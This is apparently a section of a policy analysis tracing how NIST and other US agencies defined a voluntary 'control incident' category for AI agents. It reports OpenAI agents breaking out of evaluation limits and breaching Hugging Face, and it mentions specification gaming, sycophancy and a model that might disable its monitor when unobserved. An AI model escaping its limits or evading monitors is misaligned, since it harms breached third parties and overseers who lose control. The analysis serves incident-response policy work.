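### What best explains the new category

The agencies may have created the category because of the summer's incidents, because commenters asked for it, or because NIST's work on incident response was already moving toward it. The dates help distinguish between these explanations.

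On 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. The page announcing it, which NIST created in March, describes a new class of incident in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, proposed two categories of incident. The AI system is the "object" of an incident when somebody attacks it, and the "subject" when harm comes from its misuse or malfunction. The paper's examples of malfunction include specification gaming and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The distinction between subject and object is nearly the same as the one between source and target in the October footnote.

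So the basic idea can't have originated with the July incidents. Raunak and Cihon traced their work to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to include AI in standards for incident response. A borrowed framework gave officials a reason to discuss specification gaming before any agent had made headlines by breaking into another company. This is one of the strongest pieces of evidence for expression, because working out how to respond to an AI incident led them to ask what counts as one.

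But the category changed a good deal between May and October:

| | May workshop: "AI-induced incident" | October practices: "control incident" |
|---|---|---|
| What defines it | Harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction | Uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits |
| Must there be harm? | Yes | No |
| Does it include misuse by people? | Yes | No |
| Main setting | Anywhere, perhaps limited to national security and public safety | Training and evaluation |

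The incidents probably explain most of these changes. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents acted without instructions and broke out of the limits meant to contain them, which closely matches the new definition. The agencies also wrote for developers who train and test models, and said only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. If the March comments had been the main influence, the agencies would probably have written mainly for companies that use agents in offices, the setting of Anthropic's three cases.

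The comments may still have affected the details. Cihon worked on both the consultation and the May proposal, so he almost certainly knew the argument about lawful authority. The October footnote quotes the definition that Anthropic and Microsoft had complained about. But NIST had already described uncompromised models as a separate risk in January, before anyone commented, and the footnote doesn't credit a commenter. At most, this evidence supports the conclusion that the comments helped officials see where the old definition failed.

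Participants at the workshop had other precedents too. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a scheme from 2021 that already divided AI incidents into intentional and unintentional ones, with "unauthorized decisions" among the latter. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, offered a less useful precedent. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that members exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", so a developer that found a bad tendency in its model would have to present it as one of those three. A Hugging Face representative sat on the workshop's panel about responsibility for agents two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

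The agencies cite more than one cause. In the October text, they say the practices "explicitly draw from and build on existing cybersecurity best practices", and they attribute what is new to agents' autonomy and advanced hacking skills. The introduction mentions incidents but names no company. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), says a federal directive motivated the institute's report on the workshop. Most likely, the directive and the framework created a category for incidents that AI systems cause, and the summer's events then determined which incidents officials put in it first.

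### Limits of the category

The October practices, including "notify government", are voluntary, so misalignment reaches the third level of attention in them but not the fourth. A developer in OpenAI's position after the Medicare breach could wait three months to tell the authorities without violating them, although laws might require it to report sooner. The agencies also left severity scores for future work. Until they publish a scale, each developer has to decide which actions are "significant", and a developer concerned about its reputation has reasons to classify few actions that way.

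More fundamentally, the category applies only once a model has acted. If a developer discovers from a model's internal workings that it would probably disable its monitor if it thought nobody would notice, but the model has not done so and won't soon have the opportunity, the developer has learned something important. Yet it has neither a control incident nor clearly a near-miss to record. An incident category can't really avoid this limit. A fire brigade's records don't list flammable buildings either, so finding those takes a separate inspection, and the agencies haven't yet written an equivalent one for models.

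The category also depends on the limits the operator sets. The furniture-buying agent that preferred large discounts to low prices wasted £15,000 without breaking a policy or escaping oversight. It was misaligned, but its mistakes fell within its task. If the operator wrote a rule against overpaying, the next overpayment would be a control incident, but only because someone had already found the problem.

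Within days, the NSA's press release (2026) restated this definition less precisely, describing control incidents as significant actions with "real-world impacts" that are "outside of the user's intent". Read literally, this would include an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, which the definition excludes. It would also leave out an escape that affected only the developer's own test environment, which the definition allows. The release's three examples are unauthorised network activity, removal of sensitive data, and breaking into systems, all things a human hacker does. It omits the payments, machinery and messages in the footnote, so a network defender who read only the release might reasonably conclude that a control incident is a cyberattack by an AI agent.

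Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, also argues that the recommended practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and accepting reports from outsiders, but both measures depend on the organisation that runs the agent. Hugging Face's staff could see that someone was inside their systems, but could not tell from the intrusion alone whether it came from a criminal gang or another company's evaluation. They would have needed to know whom to call and whether that person could switch the agents off.

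NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, which victims are more likely to use, and to explore new resources for model developers. NIST also wants, according to its November bulletin, to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list belonged to none of these groups.
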